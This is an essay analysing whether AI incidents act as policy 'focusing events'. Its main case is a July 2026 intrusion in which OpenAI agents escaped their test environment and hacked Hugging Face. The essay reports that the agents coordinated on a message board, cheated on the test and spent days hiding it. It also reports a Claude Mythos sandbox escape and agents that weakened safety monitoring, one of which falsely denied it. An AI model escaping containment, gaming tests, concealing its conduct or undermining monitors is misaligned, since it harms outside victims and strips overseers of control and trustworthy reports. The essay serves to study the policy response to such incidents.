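Kayser-Bril's history has some weaknesses too. Kayser-Bril credits the 2023 extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but CAIS, a non-profit, organized it. The European Parliament added obligations for the makers of general-purpose models in the same year, so the warnings did not simply replace regulation. Schiff found that US officials were already passing over biased algorithms and self-driving car crashes between 2016 and 2020, when extreme risk had hardly entered politics, so talk of extinction cannot have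 distracted them.

The two coalitions probably missed opportunities to help each other. By November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues were advising people who feared losing control of AI to campaign on jobs and children's mental health, which suggests that the division had begun to weaken. But even a united coalition probably would not have turned the Tempe crash into a warning about superintelligence. Few people tried to make that connection because the coalitions were divided, and the nature of the harm would have made it hard to make anyway.

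### Why a rising count is not an event

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In January, Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that the database had passed its 2024 total by October 2025.

The number of new entries kept growing in 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 108 additions from November 2025 to January 2026, ending with incident 1361. A later roundup (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 from May to July, starting with incident 1471. The gap in numbering suggests another 109 were added in between, for a total of 365 in nine months, more than in all of 2025.

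However, the number of these entries doesn't show how many incidents happened in those months, because editors add incidents after they happen, sometimes much later. Atherton warns that working through old reports can create sudden clusters, and the May to July batch includes one about Kosovo. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out that figures for past years also keep changing as editors find older cases.

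The OECD counted 435 AI incidents in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD evidently uses a much broader method than the AI Incident Database, which counted fewer incidents in a year.

These counts are what Kingdon calls indicators. They show that a problem may be growing, but a hundred more entries are not a single event with a date and place. Specialists usually see them first, and no single victim can represent the total before a committee. A count also gives the Dutch scandal, which had tens of thousands of victims, the same weight as one embarrassing chatbot mistake, because each is one entry. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this by using language models to classify incidents by type and severity, since there are now too many for people to read.

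Using the incident count to explain public attention is also somewhat circular, because the AI Incident Database relies on press reports. It will grow if journalists become more interested in AI, even if AI causes no more harm. The totals also do not show whether each use of AI is becoming safer or more dangerous, because more people use AI each year.

An indicator can still act like a shock if it worsens fast enough, as COVID-19 cases did. A 55% rise in a year is large but much slower than the growth of an epidemic that doubles in days, and few people outside the field would have noticed it.

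### Whose injuries count

Critics can argue that AI had already had its disaster. Three Mile Island counts as a disaster, although it had no confirmed deaths. The Dutch scandal drove families into debt, broke up marriages and contributed to suicides. People who call the first a disaster and the second an administrative scandal are not ranking events by how badly they hurt people.

Most of the Dutch parents came from immigrant backgrounds, and most of the people in the Grok images were women and girls. Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires that people can reasonably define it as harmful, and people with little influence will find it harder to persuade others to see an event that way. These victims could fairly object to the claim that an AI disaster has not happened yet.

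People who worry about extreme risk have some reason to set earlier harms aside. They are asking whether an event makes it more believable that AI could escape human control, and a terrible injustice may be weak evidence about that. A person can believe both that the Dutch scandal was a disaster in which an algorithm played a part and that it revealed little about superintelligence. But it is a mistake to conclude that nothing serious has happened yet, as many people do when they talk about waiting for a warning shot.

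The label can also affect what victims receive. In January 2021, the Dutch cabinet announced a fixed payment for the parents. Amnesty complained that the scheme ignored individual circumstances and offered parents no effective redress for the algorithmic discrimination they had suffered.

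## Whether the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was a focusing event

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its AI models could hack. The two were GPT-5.6 Sol, its most advanced public model, and a more capable unreleased model. The models left the environment that OpenAI had built to contain them, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts over a million AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. OpenAI said the models were trying to cheat on the test, according to *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026).

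Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later described the scale of the incident to a Senate subcommittee (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, copies of a model that can act on a computer by themselves. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the intrusion. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it.

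The known damage was small. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack but did not know whose they were. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

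Earlier AI harms such as the Tempe crash met Birkland's criteria without making many people worry about advanced AI. The intrusion is a better test of whether an event can cause that worry, because it involved the danger that people in AI safety had warned about. Capable systems had done something serious that their developer did not want and did not immediately notice.

### How well it fits the definition

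The intrusion was sudden, and the public and officials learned of it at nearly the same time. They learned of it only because two companies chose to disclose it. Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, points out in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that no existing policy on frontier models would have required anyone to tell the public or even the government.

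The intrusion was also uncommon, as far as anyone outside the companies knew. It looked less rare within weeks, after it prompted Anthropic to search its own records and find three similar incidents, and Meta disclosed another case on August 6.

The intrusion did little harm, so it matters mainly as a sign of what Birkland calls greater future harms. People could see, without trusting a forecast, that AI agents could break into a real company against their developer's wishes, but they still had to infer that more capable agents might do something much worse. Kahn and Forlini (2026) recall in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that, before July, some AI security experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The comparison is a good one because that accident also frightened people mainly by suggesting that the experts were not in control.

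The intrusion least fits the requirement that harm be concentrated in a community. Hugging Face was the one clear victim, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked the OpenAI team and called it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had done it all by themselves. Klonick adds that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme for trusted users of its models' defensive abilities. Fishermen testify about their losses after an oil spill, whereas Hugging Face became a partner of the company responsible, so the outrage had to come from other people.

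The intrusion also produced no pictures. Lawfare illustrated Klonick's essay with OpenAI's logo and a magnifying glass, and Axios used an animation of a swarm of shapes passing under a magnifying glass. Readers of Hugging Face's notice compared the attack to the *Terminator* films. Campaigners have long borrowed images from those films, and the intrusion did not give them better ones.

### Why this incident and not an earlier one

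Little about the intrusion was new to specialists. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) argues that expert assessments and tests of hacking ability had already suggested that the best models could carry out such an attack. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay from early August, lists incidents that could have served as warnings but soon stopped getting attention.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful operations. The news made front pages, but Congress's main response was a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. That winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed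 deep in a 244-page document that Claude Mythos had escaped from a test environment. Testers had told it to try to escape, but it then posted on public web pages without being asked.

The Mexican attack did far more harm than the Hugging Face intrusion but got far less attention in Washington, so harm cannot explain the difference. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July incident got more attention because it made a better story and because OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the authority to say what mattered, told people it was important. Nobody had done this for the Mexican attack, which the public learned about from lesser-known security firms.

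Presentation can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic had also publicized the Chinese operation prominently. But human attackers were behind both the Chinese and the Mexican operations, so officials could treat them as spying and crime with better tools, which existing agencies and police forces already handle. At Hugging Face, the developer had lost control and no human had intended the attack. Claude Mythos had also gone beyond its instructions when it posted on public web pages, but testers had told it to try to escape, and it had not broken into another company's systems. None of these earlier incidents combined an unintended act, an outside victim and a prominent announcement, as the July intrusion did. Distance may also have mattered, because American officials had less reason to care about records in Mexico.

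The essay concludes that people should build systems to bring important incidents to officials' attention, rather than count on incidents to serve as warning shots on their own. Birkland would probably agree that people have to explain why an event matters. But if an incident counts largely because a company chose to emphasize it, companies also have a great deal of power to keep other incidents quiet.

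### Who used it

People who wanted stricter rules for AI responded quickly. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, renewed the group's call for an international ban. On July 28, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of AI companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter.

This mobilization was unusual because employees normally help their companies contain an issue. It is less clear how much the intrusion contributed. The organizers had probably started before OpenAI's announcement, since writing such a letter and collecting so many signatures would normally take more than a week. The letter was also mainly about AI that automates AI research, rather than hacking. The intrusion may have made some people more willing to sign, and it certainly gave the letter a more attentive audience.

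Campaigners were also learning how to talk about the intrusion. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in late July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. The message that worked across all the groups began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then used the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of an emerging problem before turning to future catastrophes. Trippenbach and colleagues had found that existential risk was the weakest theme in their own message tests, and the intrusion gave campaigners a real case with which to lead up to it. These were small groups in a research setting, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a whole electorate would respond.

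The first lawsuit over the intrusion did not come until September 29, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that it had broken the state's law on access to computers. The group asked for an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but not for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. On the same day, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute better known for its work on voting, published Toh (2026), *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*. Groups from outside AI safety had evidently begun to see the subject as part of their own work.

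### Who defended what

OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion, called it unprecedented, and described models so determined to reach a goal that they broke out. Klonick thinks OpenAI was defending itself by making a failure of ordinary precautions sound like evidence of a brilliant product. Several security specialists were less flattering, including Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

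Other companies were more worried about what the government might restrict next. On July 24, dozens of them signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories and says that OpenAI and Google signed later. On July 27, Nvidia led the launch of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition to develop open-source AI for defending computer systems.

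They had some reason to worry. Open models are thought to be only a few months behind the best closed ones, users can sometimes remove their safeguards, and nobody can recall every copy of a model that turns out to be dangerous. But the letter was only partly a response to the intrusion. Axios had reported on July 20, the day before OpenAI came forward, that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models, many of which are open.

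The intrusion itself also gave the companies a good argument. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they looked like hacking, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Nvidia could present the incident as proof that defenders need open models, while others saw it as proof that powerful models are dangerous. Supporters of nuclear power had similarly cited Three Mile Island in their favour, because the containment building held.

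Anthropic stayed out of the alliance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not support a ban on open models, but called for government testing of every model above a certain capability level before release. The industry therefore agreed that governments should not ban open models but was divided over whether they should regulate the most capable ones.

### How it reached Congress

The intrusion reached the institutional agenda in a day. On July 22, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut down or restrict their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. A bill like that takes more than a day to write, so Kingdon's account fits well. The two congressmen had a solution ready, and the intrusion gave them a problem to attach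 it to.

On August 3, the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its data on the incident, which they called "unprecedented and alarming". OpenAI published a technical report in late August. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, found that it left out many important details. He opened an investigation on September 10 and gave Altman until October 1 to answer 16 questions (Solender and Curi (2026), in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*).

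Hawley held a hearing on September 30 in a subcommittee that normally deals with disaster management. Altman declined to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety-testing company Apollo Research, told senators that "these are our warning shots". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued with Soares in 2022 about whether governments would respond sanely to a warning shot, was also a witness.

Who testified may matter more than the fact that Congress held a hearing. Vehicle safety officials explained the Tempe crash, and a committee on fraud policy examined the Dutch benefits scandal, but people who worry about losing control of AI explained the intrusion to legislators. Cybersecurity specialists could easily have taken over that role, and one did testify. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, said AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier without creating new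 kinds of attack. In Gaudette's main example, an attacker had used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico.

By Birkland's method, Painter's testimony was clearly event-centred. Gaudette's was about a different event, and Kokotajlo mostly described a future in which AI systems build their successors. Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that China would gain an advantage if American companies slowed down, while Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that censors the internet would leave AI agents uncontrolled. One hearing cannot show whether events now drive discussion of the subject in Congress, but this one quickly moved from the intrusion to other topics.

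### What was already moving

Governments had been moving towards stricter AI policy since Claude Mythos appeared in April. In June, days after President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, his administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models for two weeks. OpenAI delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 Sol until July 9 at the government's request. A week before OpenAI's disclosure, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a self-regulatory body for advanced AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the intrusion might not lead to regulation by itself but was one of several "wake-up moments" for American regulators.

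There was also other AI news in the weeks before Hawley's hearing. On September 8, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, said he was resigning because he thought AI companies were not acting responsibly. Hawley's letter to Altman cited three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. That week, Senator Bernie Sanders also announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator set safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) presents lawmakers as reacting to both the intrusion and Coxon's resignation.

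Some results, including the lawsuit, the attorneys general's letter and Hawley's questions about OpenAI's conduct, would clearly not have happened without the intrusion. The intrusion probably affected when Lieu and Moran announced their bill more than what was in it. The larger measures of the autumn are harder to attribute to the intrusion.

On September 29, the day before the hearing, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence". Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

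By December 4, members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
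| **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act** (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability when a model harms third parties in ways its developer did not intend |

The content of these measures is some evidence that the intrusion influenced them. The June order dealt with testing models before release, the problem Mythos had raised. As Toner and others pointed out in July, such testing would not have stopped the intrusion, because it happened inside OpenAI and partly involved a model unavailable to the public. The safety teams and auditors that the companies promised and the SAFE AI Act's inspectors both deal with what companies do internally, and the liability rule describes almost exactly what happened to Hugging Face. This is not proof, because experts had proposed similar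 ideas for years, but someone who knew only about Mythos would have had less reason to choose them.

None of the three proposals had become law, and Congress's record gives little reason to expect that they will. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and its safeguards, and Congress did little in response. The SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer.

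### Klonick's objection

Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, accepts that the intrusion was real and serious but objects to how OpenAI and many of its critics described it. Both described a machine too powerful to contain, which makes a kill switch seem the natural remedy. Klonick thinks the evidence pointed to a company that had lowered its models' safeguards for a test and contained them poorly. Suitable remedies would then be more mundane, such as compulsory incident reports, audits of testing, liability for harm to outsiders and security standards. Klonick also warns that a bad rule is hard to replace. Website cookie notices are a familiar example.

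The warning about hasty laws is sensible, and Congress did begin with a bill named after a kill switch. But that bill also included the incident reports that Klonick wanted. By December, auditors and liability were prominent in the main proposals, so the debate had moved at least partly in Klonick's direction. Legislators who took the risk of runaway AI seriously were considering fairly ordinary rules for companies.

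Klonick wrote in July, before Painter told the Senate about the agents' message board and their attempts to hide their cheating. Poor containment can explain how the agents got out, but not why they coordinated with one another or spent days covering their tracks. A better-built test environment would not have removed whatever in their training led them to do this. OpenAI could have been careless with systems that were also hard to control. If so, Congress has reason to regulate both containment, which Klonick calls the "door", and the systems themselves.

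### What the polls show

Quinnipiac University asked Americans about AI's effect on their daily lives in March and again in September, which makes its surveys the best comparison of opinion before and after the intrusion. *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (The Star, 2026) reports the March result, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports the September one. Opinion on whether AI is developing too fast has to be compared across pollsters: Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026), and an AP-NORC survey reported in Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares opinion in 2023 and 2026.

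| Opinion | Before the intrusion | After it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI will do more harm than good in daily life** | 55% (Quinnipiac, March) | 53% (Quinnipiac, September) |
| **AI is developing too fast** | 63% (Pew, February); 71% (YouGov, May) | 64% (AP-NORC, October) |
| **Concerned that AI could end humanity: liberals** | 42% (YouGov, 2023) | 61% (YouGov, 2026) |
| **Concerned that AI could end humanity: conservatives** | 45% (YouGov, 2023) | 44% (YouGov, 2026) |

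The public's general view of AI hardly changed between March and September. It had changed much more in the year before, when the share of Americans expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points. Worry was also rising slowly before the July intrusion. In June, 73% of people told Reuters/Ipsos they were worried about the growing use of AI, up from 68% in 2023 (The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026)). In the last week of June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% a year earlier.

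A question about daily life may miss the fear that the intrusion would cause, because people could become more afraid of rogue agents without expecting ChatGPT to make their own lives worse. In September, 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a similar majority in another poll. In early June, 27% of voters thought that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The difference between that figure and the other two doesn't measure a rise in fear, because people can be concerned about a possibility without thinking it likely.

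YouGov's comparison uses the same question, and the 19-point rise among liberals is large. However, the comparison covers three years in which people also saw ChatGPT spread, companies blame layoffs on AI, and Mythos appear. Estimates of Three Mile Island's effect on opinion have the same problem. The September polls also came just after Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* both connect their polls with warnings from people in the industry. If worry did jump that month, insiders' warnings may have contributed as much as the intrusion.

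Even after the intrusion, 52% of Americans in Quinnipiac's September survey were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. Support for regulation did not depend on which worried them more, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Krueger had predicted that a frightened public would favour a simple halt over complicated rules. In the Quinnipiac survey, a substantial minority of 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

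Salience, meaning how important people think an issue is compared with others, matters more than these opinions for judging whether AI risk needs a disaster to get public attention. In Jain's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in late October. The intrusion had not pushed AI to the top, although it may have moved AI up the list.

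Officials therefore seem to have responded more strongly than voters did. This is especially odd among Republicans. Fifteen Republican attorneys general and a Republican senator pursued OpenAI, yet YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that only 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 53% of Democrats. The intrusion was a focusing event for Congress and people who work on AI policy, but for most of the public it was probably one of several alarming stories.

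### Whether attention faded

The dates of television coverage suggest that the story kept returning to the news, but they are only a rough guide to whether attention faded. A weekly count of searches or news stories would be the best measure. In early August, Delangue called the intrusion "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). CBS covered it again at the end of the month, after OpenAI's technical report, in *Shocking details of OpenAI models' Hugging Face hack* (2026). *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) followed Coxon's resignation. Members of Congress were still writing bills four months after the intrusion, whereas opposition to offshore drilling had nearly returned to its old level about four months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

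New disclosures account for much of this. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and one of them had falsely denied it.

An event can prolong attention to a subject by leading people to earlier incidents. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, before the intrusion, but they attracted attention in the autumn because people now had a reason to look for them and knew what they meant. Investigators of Three Mile Island had likewise gone back to the earlier stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

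The most serious of the older cases was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said that the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November, the government was working on tougher rules for AI.

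The Medicare breach does not meet Birkland's requirement that officials and the public learn of an event soon after it happens, and the direct harm was again small. But the Australian government complained, which Hugging Face had not done. It had found out three months late, so it had an obvious grievance against OpenAI, and it had the power to make laws in response. If Australia had announced the breach in June, many people might have seen it as one more failure of a government website, but by September they had already heard of AI agents breaking into systems where nobody had sent them.

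## How attention would probably behave after a serious AI accident

In his 1998 article on focusing events, Birkland wrote that failures of high technology, such as widespread shutdowns of computer networks, are easier to contain while the harm is invisible and ambiguous. Anyone can see oil on a beach, but when a network fails, most people see a blank screen and depend on the company responsible to tell them what happened.

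A shutdown of this kind took place on July 19, 2024, when the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting banks and hospitals, according to ABC News' *CrowdStrike executive apologizes to Congress for July global tech outage*. CrowdStrike did quite well by accepting the blame, although Birkland's remark would suggest that it had little chance of containing the issue, since people could see the harm and nobody seriously disputed the cause. Three days after the outage, the House Homeland Security Committee asked the chief executive, George Kurtz, to testify, but it held its first hearing in late September with a senior vice-president, Adam Meyers, according to the committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024). Meyers apologized and stressed that the outage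 was not a cyberattack. Some members praised the company's response, according to American Banker's *Following acceptance of blame, lawmakers impressed by CrowdStrike's 'humility'*.

Hawley's hearing on the Hugging Face intrusion also took place about ten weeks after the public learned the cause. But in 2026 two members of Congress had announced a bill within a day, even though the intrusion had grounded no flights. People who feared losing control of AI had developed their arguments for years, while few people had campaigned against careless software updates. A bug in an update also gives people little reason to expect something much worse.

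### What the reaction depends on

Earlier disasters suggest that the reaction to an AI accident would depend mostly on how visible the harm is, how quickly investigators can publicly establish the cause, whether organized coalitions are ready to use the event and already have proposals, and what else is in the news.

Events that kill more people tend to get more attention, though the death toll may matter little when it is low. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles from 466 news sources to see which disasters journalists cover in other countries. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got far more coverage than floods and droughts, and coverage was strongly related to the number of deaths. García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, counted visits to Wikipedia articles about aircraft crashes. The death toll made no difference to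 the peak number of visits to an English article below about 40 deaths, but above that, visits rose steeply with the number of deaths. The researchers chose this threshold by eye, and only 38 crashes were above it, so it is a rough estimate.

After adjusting for the number of deaths, a crash involving a North American airline drew almost 50 times as much attention on English Wikipedia as one involving an African airline. An AI accident that killed a few people would therefore probably get much more attention in Washington if it happened in Ohio than if it happened in Kenya.

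Other news can crowd out even a large disaster. Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* examined the US response to about 5,000 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002 and found that the government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. By one of its measures, a disaster at the busiest time for news had to cause six times as many casualties as one at the quietest time to have the same chance of relief, according to Duck of Minerva's *The Olympics Make You Care Less About Milwaukee*. Sending relief is a much simpler decision than regulating an industry, so the figure would not carry over to AI. But an AI accident during an election or a war would probably get less attention than the same accident when there was little other news.

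### What insiders expect

In early June 2026, a panel at a Dublin conference of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, discussed which "shock event" might push governments to regulate AI. According to Bracy, the moderator, Simon MacDougall, said "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". He thought timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine all mattered.

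The panel considered AI-assisted cyberattacks, harm to children and failures of critical infrastructure, including banks. Gill Whitehead, a visiting policy fellow at Oxford, said society had a "very low tolerance for harm to children", but Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute pointed out that causes are hard to prove when a child talks privately to a chatbot. He said action on social media had needed whistleblowers and internal company studies. Whitehead thought infrastructure failures would probably provoke the least emotion of the three.

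The panel covered cyberattacks mainly as something people would do with AI. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that its agents had carried out a cyberattack without being instructed to. Specialists can evidently come close to predicting the next event and still miss what makes it alarming.

AI companies are also preparing for a catastrophe. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios on October 9 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might follow one. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut people off from financial services, the internet, or even power or water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs such exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. There is therefore better evidence that the exercises take place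 than there is for what executives expect, which comes from people Curi does not name.

Much of the preparation consists of educating members of Congress. The executives believe that regulation cannot pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. In Kingdon's terms, this is sensible preparation for a policy window. Their opponents also have proposals ready, including a compulsory kill switch, a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence.

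AI is more like nuclear power in 1979, when both coalitions already had their arguments, than like hurricanes, where hardly anyone had a plan for prevention. An accident could therefore get a lot of attention without changing many minds. The executives expect Congress to find AI hard to understand and politicians to worry about harming an economy that depends heavily on building data centres. They see the open-weight models already in circulation as another obstacle.

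Companies could also offer to regulate themselves. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, argues that AI companies are hostages of one another, because one company's recklessness can push the others to follow, and that they should copy the nuclear industry. The comparison is reasonable, but American utilities created their inspection body only after Three Mile Island had shown them the danger. AI companies would improve on that example if they created one before a serious accident.

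### How fast attention fades

A higher death toll can raise the peak of attention, but it does not seem to slow the decline. García-Gavilanes and colleagues found that visits to articles about aircraft crashes fell steeply for roughly the first three to ten days, regardless of how many people had died. Their model worked less well when something new happened soon after a crash, such as the discovery of a black box, because readers came back.

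*A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (Igarashi, Okada and colleagues, 2022) found much the same pattern for earthquakes, aviation accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people. Visits first fell by about a third each day, then declined much more slowly after 10 or 11 days. The paper's typical figures imply that only about 2% to 4% of peak visits remained by then. Earlier research had found a similar fast decline followed by a slow one, but over years, in citations of scientific papers and patents and in online interest in songs, films and biographies.

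Igarashi and colleagues explain the two phases by supposing that most readers are briefly curious and a smaller group stays interested. The smaller group seems similar to a policy community. After an AI accident, it would include the people who write bills and sue companies, so the event could still matter even if page views fell by more than 95%.

News coverage seems to follow a similar timetable. Lugos and Gruppi (2026), in *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, collected 126,602 articles from around the time of six American disasters and six violent attacks. Coverage peaked about five days after an event and returned to its usual level after about ten. A month after the event, journalists' focus had shifted toward federal aid in the case of disasters, and toward legislation and the suspect in the case of attacks.

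If people saw an AI accident as a misfortune, they might mostly discuss aid, as they do after hurricanes, but they might discuss new laws if they saw it as somebody's wrongdoing. However, five of the six attacks were shootings, and Americans were already arguing about gun laws. That existing dispute may explain the difference between the responses to hurricanes and attacks better than the type of event does.

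These studies apply best to sudden events. Igarashi and colleagues left out any event whose page views peaked five or more days after it happened. That rule might have excluded the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI did not come forward until five days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

### Three hypothetical accidents

The predictions in the table are informed guesses based on earlier events.

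| | A week of power cuts in several countries | Large financial losses with a disputed cause | An escaped system that injures nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peak of attention** | Far above the July 2026 intrusion | High only if people cannot get at their money | Below July 2026, unless the escape is plainly worse |
| **How long it lasts** | Weeks in the news, a year or more in parliaments | A week or two in the news, years among regulators | Short bursts over several months |
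| **Dominant topic** | Restoring power, then energy policy or AI | Whether banks are safe and who pays | Whether companies can control AI |
| **Defenders of present policy** | Grid operators and the AI developer | Banks, trading firms and their AI suppliers | The developer and other AI companies |
| **Closest precedent** | The Iberian blackout and Chernobyl | The 2010 "flash crash" | Three Mile Island and the Hugging Face intrusion |

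Suppose first that the power fails in several European countries, stays off in places for a week, and investigators trace the failure to an AI system. Nearly everyone affected would know about the outage within hours, and attention could not fade much until the power returned. The subject of public argument would then depend on how long the investigation took.

On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal, with a combined population of nearly 60 million, lost power. The last supplies returned after about 17 hours, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) by UKERC, a British energy research centre. The blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants (Euronews, 2026). ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member panel on March 20, 2026, almost eleven months after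 the blackout. The panel blamed many interacting factors, including poor voltage control and power stations that disconnected in quick succession. A year after the blackout, UKERC was still correcting people who thought that too much renewable energy had caused it.

In a blackout that spread across borders, an AI system would probably be one of several causes, since a well-run grid should not let a single fault spread that far. If investigators identified the system within a week or two, AI would probably dominate the debate. If they took eleven months, most people would already have blamed solar panels, a foreign government or the power companies. The developer would say the grid was badly protected, and the grid operators would say the product had not worked as promised. Security firms would probably argue that the grid needed more AI to defend it, as Nvidia and its allies did after the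 Hugging Face intrusion.

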